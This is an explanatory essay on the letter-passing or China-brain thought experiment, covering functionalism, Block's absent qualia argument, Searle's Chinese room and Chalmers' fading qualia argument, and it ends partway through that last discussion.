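# Could People Passing Letters Make a Conscious System? What Physical and Computational Processes Suffice for Experience

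## What is the letter-passing case, and what does it test?

The letter-passing case is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A very large number of people post letters to one another, following simple rules that give their exchange the same organisation as the activity of a working brain. Each person knows only their own small task. The question is whether the system as a whole would feel anything, beyond what its members feel. Nobody has built such a system, and there are not enough people alive to build one at full size. Philosophers discuss it because several leading theories of consciousness imply that it would be conscious, which many people find very hard to accept.

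### Experience, and conditions that guarantee it

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) explains the term through examples such as the sting of a pinch on the back of the hand, a silently hummed tune, thirst, and dizziness. He contrasts them with mental processes that nobody experiences, such as the early stages of vision that extract an object's shape from the light on the retina. He uses examples because researchers have not agreed on a measurement that detects consciousness or on a definition in terms of its causes and effects. Without an agreed measurement, any verdict on whether people passing letters form a conscious system has to come from a theory or from intuition.

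Only some theories of consciousness can imply that a crowd of people passing letters is conscious. A sufficient condition guarantees consciousness in any system that meets it. A necessary condition is one that every conscious system must meet, though meeting it may not be enough. Heavy rain, for example, is sufficient for a wet street but not necessary, since a burst water main will also wet it. If a theorist claims only that consciousness requires some feature, the crowd can't be conscious without that feature, but having it doesn't show that the crowd is conscious. A theorist who claims that the feature is sufficient must accept that every system with it is conscious, however odd, including the crowd if it has the feature.

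### Functionalism in three strengths

The case bears hardest on functionalism, the view that having the right functional organisation is what makes a system conscious. Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's inputs, inner states and outputs, described without any mention of what the parts consist of. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), shows how such a description works with a deliberately crude theory of pain. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the cry "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replace the mental words with variables and a definition results:

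x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and x is in F₁.

Nothing after "if and only if" refers to nerves or pain. Block remarks that a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recording could satisfy this definition and feel nothing. Functionalists hold that a far richer theory of the same form would leave nothing out.

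Matching a person's behaviour is not enough to have a person's functional organisation. A giant table that paired every possible input with a suitable output might behave like a person, but Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, judges that it would probably be too different inside. A system must also meet Block's condition that, given a different input or starting state, it would still have responded as the original would. A crowd that re-enacted a recorded sequence of letters, posting each one on schedule whatever came in, would fail that condition.

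Schwitzgebel's essay separates three positions that people often confuse. Bare functionalism is the claim that whatever plays the causal role of a mental state is that state. A bare functionalist can still require the state to have concrete effects. Schwitzgebel compares pain to poison: just as a substance with no tendency to sicken anyone isn't poison, a system with no tendency to scream, protest or avoid isn't in pain. A bare functionalist can therefore agree with John Searle and other critics of computational theories, who point out that a computer model of an oven doesn't cook a turkey.

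Computational functionalism holds that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the physical inputs and outputs, so it does not require concrete effects. Theorists disagree about what counts as a computation. On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's account, which Schwitzgebel uses as his example, a process computes only if it follows rules to manipulate variables that matter solely for their possible values, such as 0 or 1, and not for their physical make-up. Digital computational functionalism adds that the computation is digital, whereas some theorists think the brain computes with continuous quantities or in some way of its own.

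People who hold these positions can reach different verdicts on the crowd. Counting letters in daily rounds is a digital process, so a digital computational functionalist has to accept that a crowd running the right process is conscious, even if its outputs are letters meant to move a hand that doesn't exist. Someone who thinks the relevant computation is analog can ask whether discrete letters reproduce it. A bare functionalist can withhold judgement until the crowd is connected to a body that reacts, for example by flinching.

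Functionalism's rivals here are physically grounded accounts, which hold that consciousness depends on specific physical properties of a system and not only on what it does, described abstractly. In the simplest version Schwitzgebel describes, a person feels pain because certain neurons are active in a certain way, so without neurons, or something sufficiently like them, there is no pain. Other theorists propose that consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields, rhythms of activity or the chemistry of living tissue. If any of these accounts is right, a crowd could copy the brain's organisation exactly and still not be conscious.

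### Building the crowd

In the crowd version, each person plays one neuron. A neuron receives signals at junctions called synapses. When the combined effect of those signals is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to all the neurons downstream of it. Each person therefore gets a threshold number and a list of addresses, one for each of their neuron's outgoing connections. Every morning, they count the letters that have arrived. If the count passes the threshold, they post a letter, which can be blank, to every address on the list. Otherwise, they post nothing.

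Real synapses differ in strength, and some make the next neuron less likely to fire. To copy this, senders write a positive or negative number on each letter, and the recipient adds up the numbers instead of counting the letters. Suppose a man has a threshold of 4 and receives letters marked 3, 2 and −2. His total is 3, so he sends nothing. Without the −2, he would have reached 5 and written to everyone on his list.

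Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, on how much computation would match a brain, starts from the same simplification, counting each spike that arrives at a synapse as one addition. The report also lists what such a model omits. A neuron's firing rule may be much more complicated than a threshold, learning changes the connections over time, and cells also affect one another in other ways, including through chemical modulators and direct electrical influence. A longer rulebook can capture much of this. Its rules might require each person to carry over part of yesterday's total, or to raise the number on letters to a certain address after certain kinds of day. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether any rulebook can capture everything that matters for experience.

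The crowd also needs senses and muscles. Block gives his crowd an artificial body, connected by radio. In the postal version, clerks beside a robot could send letters to the right addresses whenever one of its sensors responds, and move a limb when they receive letters from the people who play motor neurons. Because letters travel slowly, the robot would need surroundings that change as slowly as its brain does.

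The number of letters depends on how many neurons and synapses the brain has and how often the neurons fire. The best count of neurons in an adult male brain that Coefficient Giving's report cites is 86.1 billion, plus or minus about 8 billion, so the crowd needs more than ten times the number of people now alive. Estimates of the number of synapses are less certain and mostly fall between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The average firing rate is the least certain of the three. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, and several of the experts Carlsmith consulted used averages of 1 to 10 times a second. He settles on 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. On one calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally gets.

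One letter stands for one spike crossing one synapse, so multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives the number of letters per second of brain activity. Each round of letters can take one day and represent one millisecond, which is roughly how long a spike lasts and short enough that no neuron needs to fire twice in a round. One second of brain activity then takes 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months.

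| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Average spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Letters for one second of brain activity | 10 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Letters per day, over 1,000 days | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Letters reaching one person per day, on average | about 0.1 | about 12 |
| Average wait between one person's postings | about 27 years | about 2.7 years |

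AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* separately estimates between 18 and 640 trillion signals a second, which falls within the same range. It uses slightly different inputs (180 to 320 trillion synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second) and assumes that busy neurons have about as many synapses as quiet ones. If the true firing rate were 10 spikes a second, the high estimate would grow tenfold.

Most members would receive few letters on most days and would reach their threshold mainly by adding up what arrived over many days, so the system would depend heavily on the rule about carrying over old totals. A minute of brain activity would take about 164 years and an hour nearly 10,000, so members would have to pass their rulebooks on to successors. Block sees no reason why the time scale should matter, though others tie experience to processes that have a characteristic speed.

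### One clerk, and ordinary letters

One person could in principle do all of this alone. In the single-clerk version, a worker keeps a ledger with a page for every neuron, goes through the pages in turn, does the sums and writes in the results. At one addition a second, without sleep, the clerk would need somewhere between 300,000 and 32 million years for one second of brain activity. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's "paper machine" of 1948, a program in plain language for a human to carry out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts that Turing wrote one that played chess, and that its operator did not need to know the game. Searle's Chinese room of 1980 has the same form. A man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese sensibly by following written instructions for manipulating the characters.

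The clerk and the crowd can carry out the same computation, but they differ physically. In the crowd, one person's posting makes another person post, so members affect one another directly, as neurons do. The clerk's neurons are entries in a book, which affect one another only through the clerk, who handles them one at a time. A theorist who thinks only the computation matters has to treat the two cases alike, while one who cares about causal relations among a system's actual parts may accept that the crowd is conscious but deny that the clerk's system is.

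People who write ordinary letters to friends, creditors and newspapers are not copying a brain, so the functionalist argument for the crowd does not apply to them. They do, however, form a network in which messages cause further messages. If a theory's sufficient condition for consciousness mentions only something general, such as a certain kind of interaction among parts, it is fair to ask whether ordinary correspondents meet it.

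### Where the case comes from

The oldest known relative of the case is *The Game*, a Soviet science fiction story by the physicist Anatoly Mickevich, writing as Dneprov (1961). In it, Professor Zarubin seats 1,400 young mathematicians in a Moscow stadium and has them pass binary numbers to their neighbours, doing small calculations on the way. They do this for about four hours without knowing why. The next day he tells them that they have acted as a computer, a Soviet model named Ural, and translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. The players stand in for memory cells, switches and delay lines, so the story involves many people, as in the crowd case, but they carry out a program, as the clerk does, instead of simulating a brain.

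Philosophers seem to have arrived at the idea independently. In 1974 Lawrence Davis gave a talk at MIT about a giant robot whose inner workings were telephone lines and offices full of staff, arranged to satisfy whatever functionalist theory of pain one prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Daniel Dennett's 1978 summary of the talk. Also in 1978, Block described the version that became famous, in which the billion inhabitants of China, each with a two-way radio, run an artificial body for an hour.

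In Block's own text, each citizen handles one square of a machine table, which gives an output and a next state for every combination of inner state and input. Block illustrates such tables with a machine that sells a Coke for a dime. It has two states, "nothing paid yet" and "a nickel paid", and takes two kinds of coin, so its table has four squares and four people could act it out. In the national version, satellites display the current state to everyone, and at each step only the citizen whose square matches the state and the input acts. This reproduces a person's inputs, outputs and sequence of overall states, but not the signals between neurons, which the letter version is meant to reproduce. Later accounts often say that Block's citizens play neurons, and the Stanford entry describes them as having lists of numbers to telephone, which is very close to the letter version.

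The version with letters has no known single author. The letters themselves don't matter to a functionalist. In Popular Science's *Is A Simulated Brain Conscious?*, 86 billion people in a field instead throw water balloons at one another, following rules in a manual, and eventually model a second or two of human thought.

### What the members' minds leave open

The fact that every member of the crowd is conscious does not settle whether the crowd as a whole is. Dneprov's characters argue about a similar question. The mathematicians, having acted as the machine and understood nothing, conclude that machines cannot think. A student named Golovin objects that they had acted as single neurons, and that nobody believes a single neuron has thoughts. Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to the people producing them. Golovin sits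 down, but he has the better argument. Zarubin's reply makes the conclusion sound silly without showing that it is false. His own inference, that the whole does not understand because no part does, would also prove that no brain understands anything.

The philosopher David Cole made the point more carefully in 1984. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and aware of its own interactions with neighbouring neurons. He argued that the neurons would find it incredible that their joint activity produced someone who understands English. They would be wrong, because the understanding belongs to him and not to any of them. A person in the letter-passing crowd is in no better position than one of Cole's neurons to judge whether the crowd feels anything.

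If conscious parts rule out a conscious whole, the letter-passing crowd cannot be conscious. Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, stipulated that nothing that feels pain can divide into parts that each have the organisation needed for feeling pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain. Block, a critic of functionalism, thinks the stipulation fails. He imagines a region of space where tiny intelligent beings fly ships that behave like our elementary particles. A traveller who ate and breathed there for some years would come to consist mostly of such ships, and Block sees no reason why she should feel pain any less. On his view, what seems to matter is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. The people's minds contribute very little in the letter-passing crowd, since a sorting machine at each address could do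 the counting and posting equally well without changing the system's organisation.

This means that any answer to whether the crowd is conscious has to come from facts about the crowd as a whole: its organisation, the computation it carries out, or its physical make-up. None of this makes it likely that the crowd is conscious.

### Too much or too little

Block names two errors a theory can make about the crowd. One is liberalism, which is attributing minds to things that have none. Functionalists had accused behaviourists of this error, because behaviourists look only at inputs and outputs and so have to credit a mind to anything that responds in the right way, whatever happens inside it. Block makes the same charge against functionalism. If the crowd feels nothing, then the right functional organisation is not sufficient for experience, and any theory that says it is sufficient is too liberal.

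Chauvinism is the opposite error, denying minds to things that have them. Suppose, as Schwitzgebel does, that friendly aliens land, talk with us about philosophy and dance, and cry out and nurse their wounds when injured. We then discover that they run on hydraulics, or on light reflected through fine capillaries. If they do feel pain, a theorist who requires neurons for consciousness has excluded them only because they are unlike us. A theory that states only a sufficient condition avoids this error because it allows consciousness to arise in other ways, but it also gives no grounds for saying that the crowd lacks experience.

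Block thinks functionalists cannot avoid both errors at once, because each change that excludes the crowd also excludes some creature that should count as conscious. But nobody knows beforehand whether the crowd feels anything, so a critic who uses this case to accuse a theory of liberalism needs a reason, independent of the theory, to think the crowd feels nothing.

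## Why do many philosophers deny that such a system would feel anything?

Most arguments against the crowd's consciousness start from the reaction that it seems absurd for people posting letters to form a system that feels pain. Block tried to turn that reaction into a reason for rejecting functionalism, and his first example was a crowd of tiny people inside a head.

### Little men with one task each

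Block imagines a body that looks human from the outside but has a hollow skull with a group of little men working inside. Nerves from the sense organs end in a bank of lights, and buttons control the nerves that lead to the muscles. A card on the wall bears a letter that stands for the current state of the whole system. Each man carries out one line of a machine table that describes a real person.

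Suppose the card shows a G. This alerts the men who handle the G lines. One of them has a single job, which is to press button 191 and replace the G with an M when light 17 comes on. He needn't know what the light or the button is for. Together the men make the body respond to everything as the person would. Block's nation with radios is the same arrangement on a larger scale.

The simplest kind of functionalism identifies each mental state with a state in such a table. Let Q be a toothache and S the table state that the theory identifies with it. Block's argument then goes as follows:

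1. If the theory is true, Q and S are the same state, so any system in S has a toothache.
2. The little men, or the nation, can put the whole system into S.
3. It is doubtful whether the system then has a toothache, or feels anything at all.
4. It is therefore doubtful whether Q and S are the same state, and so whether the theory is true.

Block named this the Absent Qualia Argument, because philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia. Step 3 expresses only a doubt, so the conclusion does too. In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, a reply to Block, Shoemaker argues the opposite, that nothing could have the full functional organisation of a creature with feelings and yet lack feelings.

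Block doubts the system's feelings more than its beliefs, because two people could apparently function alike and still have different experiences. He imagines identical twins, one of whom receives lenses at birth that swap red and green. At 21 the twins are functionally alike. Both call grass green, yet grass may look to one of them the way a fire hydrant looks to the other. Beliefs don't seem to allow such a swap. If one twin believed that a shop was open and the other that it was shut, they would act differently in some situation.

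Block grants that some crowds would have beliefs. If the little men reproduced the steps that scientific psychology finds in human thought, every psychological theory true of us would also be true of the system. When one of the men filed away a sentence, we would have reason to say that the system remembered it. The letter-passing crowd copies the brain neuron by neuron, so it should qualify if its rulebook is good enough. But Block sees no similar reason to think such a system has experiences, unless having an experience is just processing information in a certain way, which he considers controversial at best.

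### From a doubt to a verdict

Block accepts that finding an idea absurd proves little. People once found it absurd that the earth moves, but stopped when a well-supported theory contradicted them. He therefore argues that we should not accept a doctrine if it has an absurd consequence that we have no independent reason to believe, we can't explain the absurdity away, and we had no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place. In *The China Brain*, an abridged version of his paper, he says this shifts the burden of proof to functionalists, who owe us a reason to believe their theory.

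Some functionalists reply that their theory is the best available account of how minds relate to bodies. Block answers that this problem may have no solution of the kind philosophers are looking for, and that the best of several bad solutions may still be false.

Philosophers still raise this doubt. In *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, Mogensen asks whether it is really plausible that every system with the right organisation is conscious, even one made of beer cans and string, or of a large group of people with walkie-talkies.

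### The objection that brains look no better

Block himself acknowledges the difficulty that no physical mechanism seems likely to have feelings, and that a brain seems no more likely to have them than a group of little men. If this apparent implausibility counts against the crowd, it should also count against the brain.

He answers that people know they have experiences and know they have brains, so they know that brains can have experiences, however unpromising brains look. This is a good reason to exempt the brain from doubt, but if anything it weakens the case against the crowd. The brain is the only mechanism on which anyone can check the reaction "surely that feels nothing", and the reaction is wrong there, so it deserves little trust when applied to the crowd.

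Knowledge of our own case also can't show which feature of the brain matters. Every system that we know to be conscious has both a brain's organisation and living neurons, whereas the crowd has at most the organisation. Someone who had only ever seen wooden boats couldn't tell whether the wood or the shape kept them afloat. William Lycan argues in the National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) that every problem about experience in machines, including the absent qualia puzzle, is equally a problem about experience in humans, and that to think otherwise is chauvinism or a fallacy. He may well be right about the theoretical puzzles, since nobody can explain how neurons produce a toothache either. But Block's point is about evidence, and we know from our own toothaches that humans have experiences, while we have no such evidence about machines.

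A reader commenting on Mogensen's essay disputes even that difference. The reader argues that introspection responds only to causal details that a brain and a simulation of it share, so a brain has no better introspective reason than the simulation to believe in its own experience. The crowd's robot would also insist that it felt pain. Block can reply that he relies on the pain itself rather than on his words about it, and that a crowd without pain would have only the words. That reply is consistent, but it can't help an outside observer find out whether the crowd has pain.

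Block considers two ways you might respond if an X-ray showed that your own head was full of trained fleas, each carrying out one line of your machine table. You might no longer be sure that you had feelings, and then his doubt about flea-run systems would extend to you. Or you might still be certain, and then at least one flea-run system would have feelings. He compares the second possibility to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. Someone who doubts that any flea-run system has feelings, and knows that he has them, also doubts that fleas run his own head. This is a fair defence, but it shows that Block's doubt is modest, since he thinks a conscious system of fleas or little men could exist but probably doesn't.

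He also points to a difference in origin. When a person screams and winces, pain is the best explanation. When the crowd's body does so, the explanation may instead be that its builders designed it to act like us, whereas nobody designed us to act like anything. This undercuts the crowd's screams as evidence of pain, but it doesn't show that the crowd feels none. An actor's scream on stage is poor evidence of pain, but the actor may still be in pain, perhaps from stepping on a nail.

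Damage to the robot's skin sets off a particular scream, through the same sequence of functional states as in a person. The builders' intentions explain only why the crowd is organised that way. Block mentions in passing a newly made cell-for-cell duplicate of you. Its makers would also have designed it to match you, and few people would doubt its toothache for that reason. If design ruled out feeling, a crowd that became organised in the right way by accident could be conscious, while an identical crowd assembled on purpose could not. Design is a reason to be cautious about what behaviour proves, but it is hard to see how it could be more than that.

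Block suggests another source for the reaction, the most reasonable one. Our mental states may depend on our particular psychology and nervous system, so we should not attribute mental states to a system that differs from us in both merely because it fits a description that also fits us. This reasoning applies fully to the little men but less to the letter-passing crowd, which reproduces the signals between neurons and lacks only the cells.

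### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) starts from one person's point of view to argue against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no, although the story doesn't say so.

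Searle then imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching one batch to another. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. People outside know that one batch is a story, another is a set of questions, and the sheets he passes out are the answers, but he doesn't. After some practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, but he does that by understanding them. In the Chinese case he has everything a program could give him and still understands nothing, so he concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding.

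Searle's claim is about understanding, and applying it to feeling takes a further step that he was not always willing to take. In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he complained that Daniel Dennett had misstated the argument as one about consciousness, when its point was that the man doesn't grasp the meanings at all, consciously or unconsciously. By 2010, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was describing the conclusion in terms of consciousness. The parallel argument about feeling is that a clerk who does the calculations that simulate a brain with toothache needn't have a toothache, just as the man in the room needn't know Chinese.

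Most philosophers side with Searle about the room. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe* (2021) reports that 67% of respondents thought the room did not understand Chinese and 18% thought it did. Yet functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness (33%), ahead of dualism (22%) and the theory that mental states are brain states (13%). If roughly the same people answered both questions, many functionalists do not accept that the room understands.

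Functionalists can consistently deny that Searle's original room understands Chinese, as David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson do in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*. Someone who understands the Chinese word for "book" can respond to books, whereas the room responds only to words. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson therefore think the room lacks part of the functional organisation that understanding requires.

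### The man and the system

The standard objection to Searle is the systems reply, which holds that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. Searle also finds it hard to take seriously the idea that a person who understands no Chinese could form, together with "bits of paper", something that does.

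Block has doubts about functionalism, but he thinks this answer fails. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, a reconstruction of the debate from both men's writings, presents his argument that Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. Similarly, Searle in his room is a system that understands English, and he carries out the work of another system that may understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

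If the man memorises the rules, the second system becomes part of him, but we still can't infer that it lacks whatever he lacks. A part can have properties that the whole doesn't, as a man's kidneys are bean-shaped though he isn't. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagine a man in Dallas, Tex, whose room controls a robot body in Hong Kong using a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman, Lin. Lin may believe that she is entering Kowloon while Tex has never heard of it. If Tex memorises the program, they say, he and Lin share a brain. They compare this to a Macintosh that runs Windows by imitating another machine's chip. The Macintosh operating system can't report what is in the Windows menus, even though its own calculations put them there.

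Memorising the program would also be harder than it sounds if the program copies a brain, because the man would have to keep track of at least 100 trillion connections, about as many as his own brain has. Searle granted the man "a super memory and a super intelligence" in The New York Review of Books in 1982. But nobody has experience of being such a person, or any basis for saying how many minds he would have.

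Searle's reply to Dennett in that exchange avoids the faulty inference. He grants that a whole can have properties that its parts lack, but argues that neither the man nor the whole system has any way of attaching meanings to the symbols. A robot body doesn't help, in his view, since the man would just receive more symbols from its camera and send more to its motors, without knowing what any of them were for. Searle also considers a program that copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons. In this version, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything, because the pipes have the formal pattern of the brain's activity but lack the brain's power to produce mental states.

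Searle's real disagreement with functionalists is over that last claim, which the water pipes illustrate but don't support. Functionalists think the brain can produce mental states because of its pattern of causes and effects. The fact that the man sees only meaningless symbols doesn't support Searle's claim either, since he is as badly placed to judge the whole system as one of Cole's conscious neurons. Similarly, the single clerk can truthfully report that he feels no toothache while he does the sums, but his report is no evidence of whether the process he keeps going has one.

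### A mind worked out on paper

In November 2025, the website Computational Functionalism Debate, led by Chris Percy, began collecting arguments for and against digital consciousness. One entry makes the single-clerk case without mentioning what the clerk understands. Vasco reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum with his own comments.

According to computational functionalism, if an algorithm is conscious when a computer runs it, the same algorithm is conscious when someone works through it with pen and paper. That includes whatever algorithm would produce your experience at this second. If someone started the calculation a thousand years from now and took a thousand years to finish it, the handwritten sums would produce a moment of experience identical to yours. It would feel no longer than a second, and it would have to correspond to some physical structure in space and time, although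 it is very hard to say which. Vasco adds that everything a digital computer does consists of the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. He rejects computational functionalism because he can't see how any set of these operations could be conscious.

The entry lists two replies. The first is that a functionalist can accept the conclusion and deny that its weirdness is evidence against it, since quantum mechanics and relativity are weird as well. According to the entry, functionalists must then be consistent. Many of them dismiss panpsychism, the view that experience is present throughout nature, because it implies that too many things have experience, and they would need to explain why that intuition counts as evidence when this one doesn't. The second reply is to add a condition that the paper calculation fails, for instance that the process must be sufficiently concentrated in space and time.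 It is hard to find a reason for such a condition other than the wish to exclude the paper calculation. Adding one also gives up part of what made functionalism attractive, which was that the physical details don't matter.

In another reply, a forum user called Toby argues that if the brain obeys the known laws of physics, someone with unlimited time and ink could simulate yours on paper, and the simulation would express all your opinions. Toby then imagines that your real brain had never existed and there was only the simulation. Toby finds it harder to believe that you would never have existed as a conscious being than that the paper process might be conscious. This argument assumes that the simulation has your thoughts. A critic will say that it only produces a very detailed account of what you would have said.

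Vasco objected that no one could carry out such a simulation. Dividing the brain's volume by the Planck volume, the smallest that physicists consider meaningful, gives about 3 × 10¹⁰¹ units, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. The objection would matter if the simulation had to copy the brain down to the last detail that physics allows. But functionalists require only the details that affect the brain's organisation, and the estimates for neurons and synapses are more than 10⁸⁰ times smaller. Toby also pointed out that the original argument already requires an impossible amount of handwriting.

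Vasco's better argument is that a person with a pen can follow exactly the steps a digital computer follows but, he thinks, can reproduce only the inputs and outputs of a human brain. If he is right, we can deny that pen and paper or digital computers are conscious without casting doubt on our own consciousness. But a calculation of every neuron's state at every millisecond reproduces much more than inputs and outputs. Whether it leaves out anything needed for consciousness depends on which features of the brain consciousness requires, and the argument doesn't settle that.

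Functionalists can answer that any experience would belong to the activity of the clerk and paper together, not to the stack of paper itself. The process stops when the clerk puts down his pen, just as it stops in a dead brain whose structure is still intact. This is still very hard to believe. But the objection that no set of simple operations could be conscious would apply equally to the brain, since the firing of a single neuron is no more like a toothache than an AND operation is.

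### Explaining the reaction away

Block admitted that his argument would be in trouble if someone could explain why the idea of a conscious crowd seems absurd when it isn't. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suggest that it seems absurd because the crowd is so much larger than we are that we can't see it as a single thing. They imagine an intelligent being the size of a microbe travelling through a human brain. It would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals, with no overall pattern, and might insist that nothing there could be intelligent. It would be wrong, and people who deny that the crowd has a mind may be making the same mistake.

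Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson offer this explanation for beliefs and desires and leave feeling for separate discussion, but the microbe's mistake isn't specific to beliefs. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Block's little men fit inside a skull, as do his fleas, and most people find it no easier to believe that a system made of them could have a toothache than that the population of China could. In both the small and large versions, we look at the parts one at a time and know exactly what each one does. We almost never think about a brain that way. If we followed a friend's neurons one by one, we might well stop seeing the friend as someone who feels.

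Dennett thinks critics deny that the system would feel anything because they don't imagine the whole system. In his 1982 letter he complains that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" makes the system sound hardly different from a man on his own. He suggests imagining a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff, which is closer to what a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker would involve. He also thinks critics look for experience at the wrong level, since a person enjoys pizza even though no part of the person, such as the mouth or stomach, does.

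Searle replied that he had always assumed the program would need a very large number of bits of paper, and that no number of them would help. To show how much Dennett was accepting, he said that a system of beer cans with the right program would have to feel thirsty, worry about itemised tax deductions and perhaps think Proust a better writer than Balzac. The example is funny because it leaves out everything between the beer cans and Proust, which was Dennett's complaint. But although we should distrust our sense that the system feels nothing if we can't imagine the whole of it, that doesn't give us a reason to think it feels something.

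In the same letter Dennett asked what the crowd could be missing. By Searle's own account, a suitable program could control a human body in every detail. Dennett found it mysterious that the brain should have an extra power to produce experience if that power made no difference to what the body did. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working quite differently inside. This comparison shows that matching behaviour doesn't guarantee matching experience, but it leaves open whether the crowd and a brain would actually differ in experience.

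By 1995 their disagreement had become more general. Dennett wrote that consciousness would stay mysterious until someone showed that some "dead obvious intuition" about it was false. His candidate was the belief that a pain has an intrinsic felt quality beyond its causes and effects. Searle replied that the existence of his experiences isn't an intuition that could turn out false. He argued that if it consciously seems to him that he is in pain, then he is conscious, because in this case there is no difference between how things seem and how they are.

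Searle has the stronger argument about his own pain in that exchange, but his reply does not support his claims about beer cans or water pipes. Nobody has access to how things seem to the beer cans, if they seem any way at all. The judgement that they feel nothing is therefore an intuition in Searle's own sense, something a person feels inclined to believe, and he accepts that such intuitions are often false. A functionalist can make this point without denying, as Dennett does, that pains have an intrinsic felt quality.

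### How much doubt survives

It is reasonable to doubt that the crowd feels anything, but mostly because we know so little. Nobody can explain why any organisation should produce experience, and every system we know to be conscious is alive and has nerve cells. Someone with no other reason to accept functionalism can fairly decline to believe that the crowd feels anything, but this doesn't give them grounds to believe that it feels nothing. The intuition against the crowd would also have counted against the brain, and the clerk's testimony is evidence only about the clerk, not about the whole system.

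The strength of the doubt also varies between versions. It is strongest for the single clerk, whose ledger lacks the direct causal connections that neurons have, and for Block's little men, who copy a person's overall states and ignore the steps between neurons. It is weakest for the letter-passing crowd with a robot body, which has a separate working part for every neuron. Under Block's principle, any of these cases justifies rejecting functionalism only if there is no good reason to believe it, so a strong enough argument for functionalism would overturn his verdict even if the crowd seemed as absurd as ever.

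## Why might the system be conscious all the same?

To overturn Block's verdict, an argument would have to give a reason to think that organisation is enough for consciousness, without relying on our intuitions about the crowd. David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, looks for such a reason by starting with a person instead of a crowd. He imagines replacing the parts of the person's brain, a few at a time, with parts of another kind. He concludes that the person's experience would stay the same throughout, whether the new parts were silicon chips, water pipes or people.

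### The principle Chalmers defends

Chalmers concludes that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has experiences of exactly the same kind. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. You describe a system's functional organisation, in his sense, by stating how many parts it has, how many states each part can be in, and how the states and outputs depend on earlier states and on inputs. The description is fine-grained if it is detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain is probably enough. The two systems must also be in matching states, since a man who is awake doesn't share the experiences of his sleeping twin.

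The principle concerns what the laws of nature allow. Chalmers accepts that we can conceive of a duplicate that feels nothing, just as we can conceive of a world in which Einstein's theory of relativity is false. He claims only that no such duplicate could exist in our world. Organisation could therefore guarantee experience even if experience is something more than organisation, as some dualists believe.

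### Fading qualia

Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a person would feel nothing. A surgeon could then turn a conscious person into this duplicate, which Chalmers names Robot, by replacing one neuron after another with a chip. The first chip detects the chemical and electrical signals that its neuron used to receive, calculates how the neuron would have responded, and sends the appropriate signals to the neighbouring cells. When a second chip replaces one of those neighbours, the two chips can communicate digitally, without chemical signals. The replacements continue until the whole brain consists of chips communicating in this way.

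Chalmers imagines the person at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. Robot, in the same seat, would cheer and complain about its head but experience nothing. Somewhere between the person and Robot, experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded.

If the experience stopped suddenly, the surgeon could switch between a vivid experience and none by swapping a single neuron in and out. Replacing that neuron bit by bit would narrow the difference to a few molecules. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law contains a jump like that. Even in systems where a tiny cause can have a huge effect, there are intermediate cases with intermediate effects.

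If experience faded instead, someone like Joe would exist about halfway along. Joe sees pale pink where the original person saw bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of a roar, and has only a twinge of headache. But he still exclaims about the brilliant uniforms and complains about the noise.

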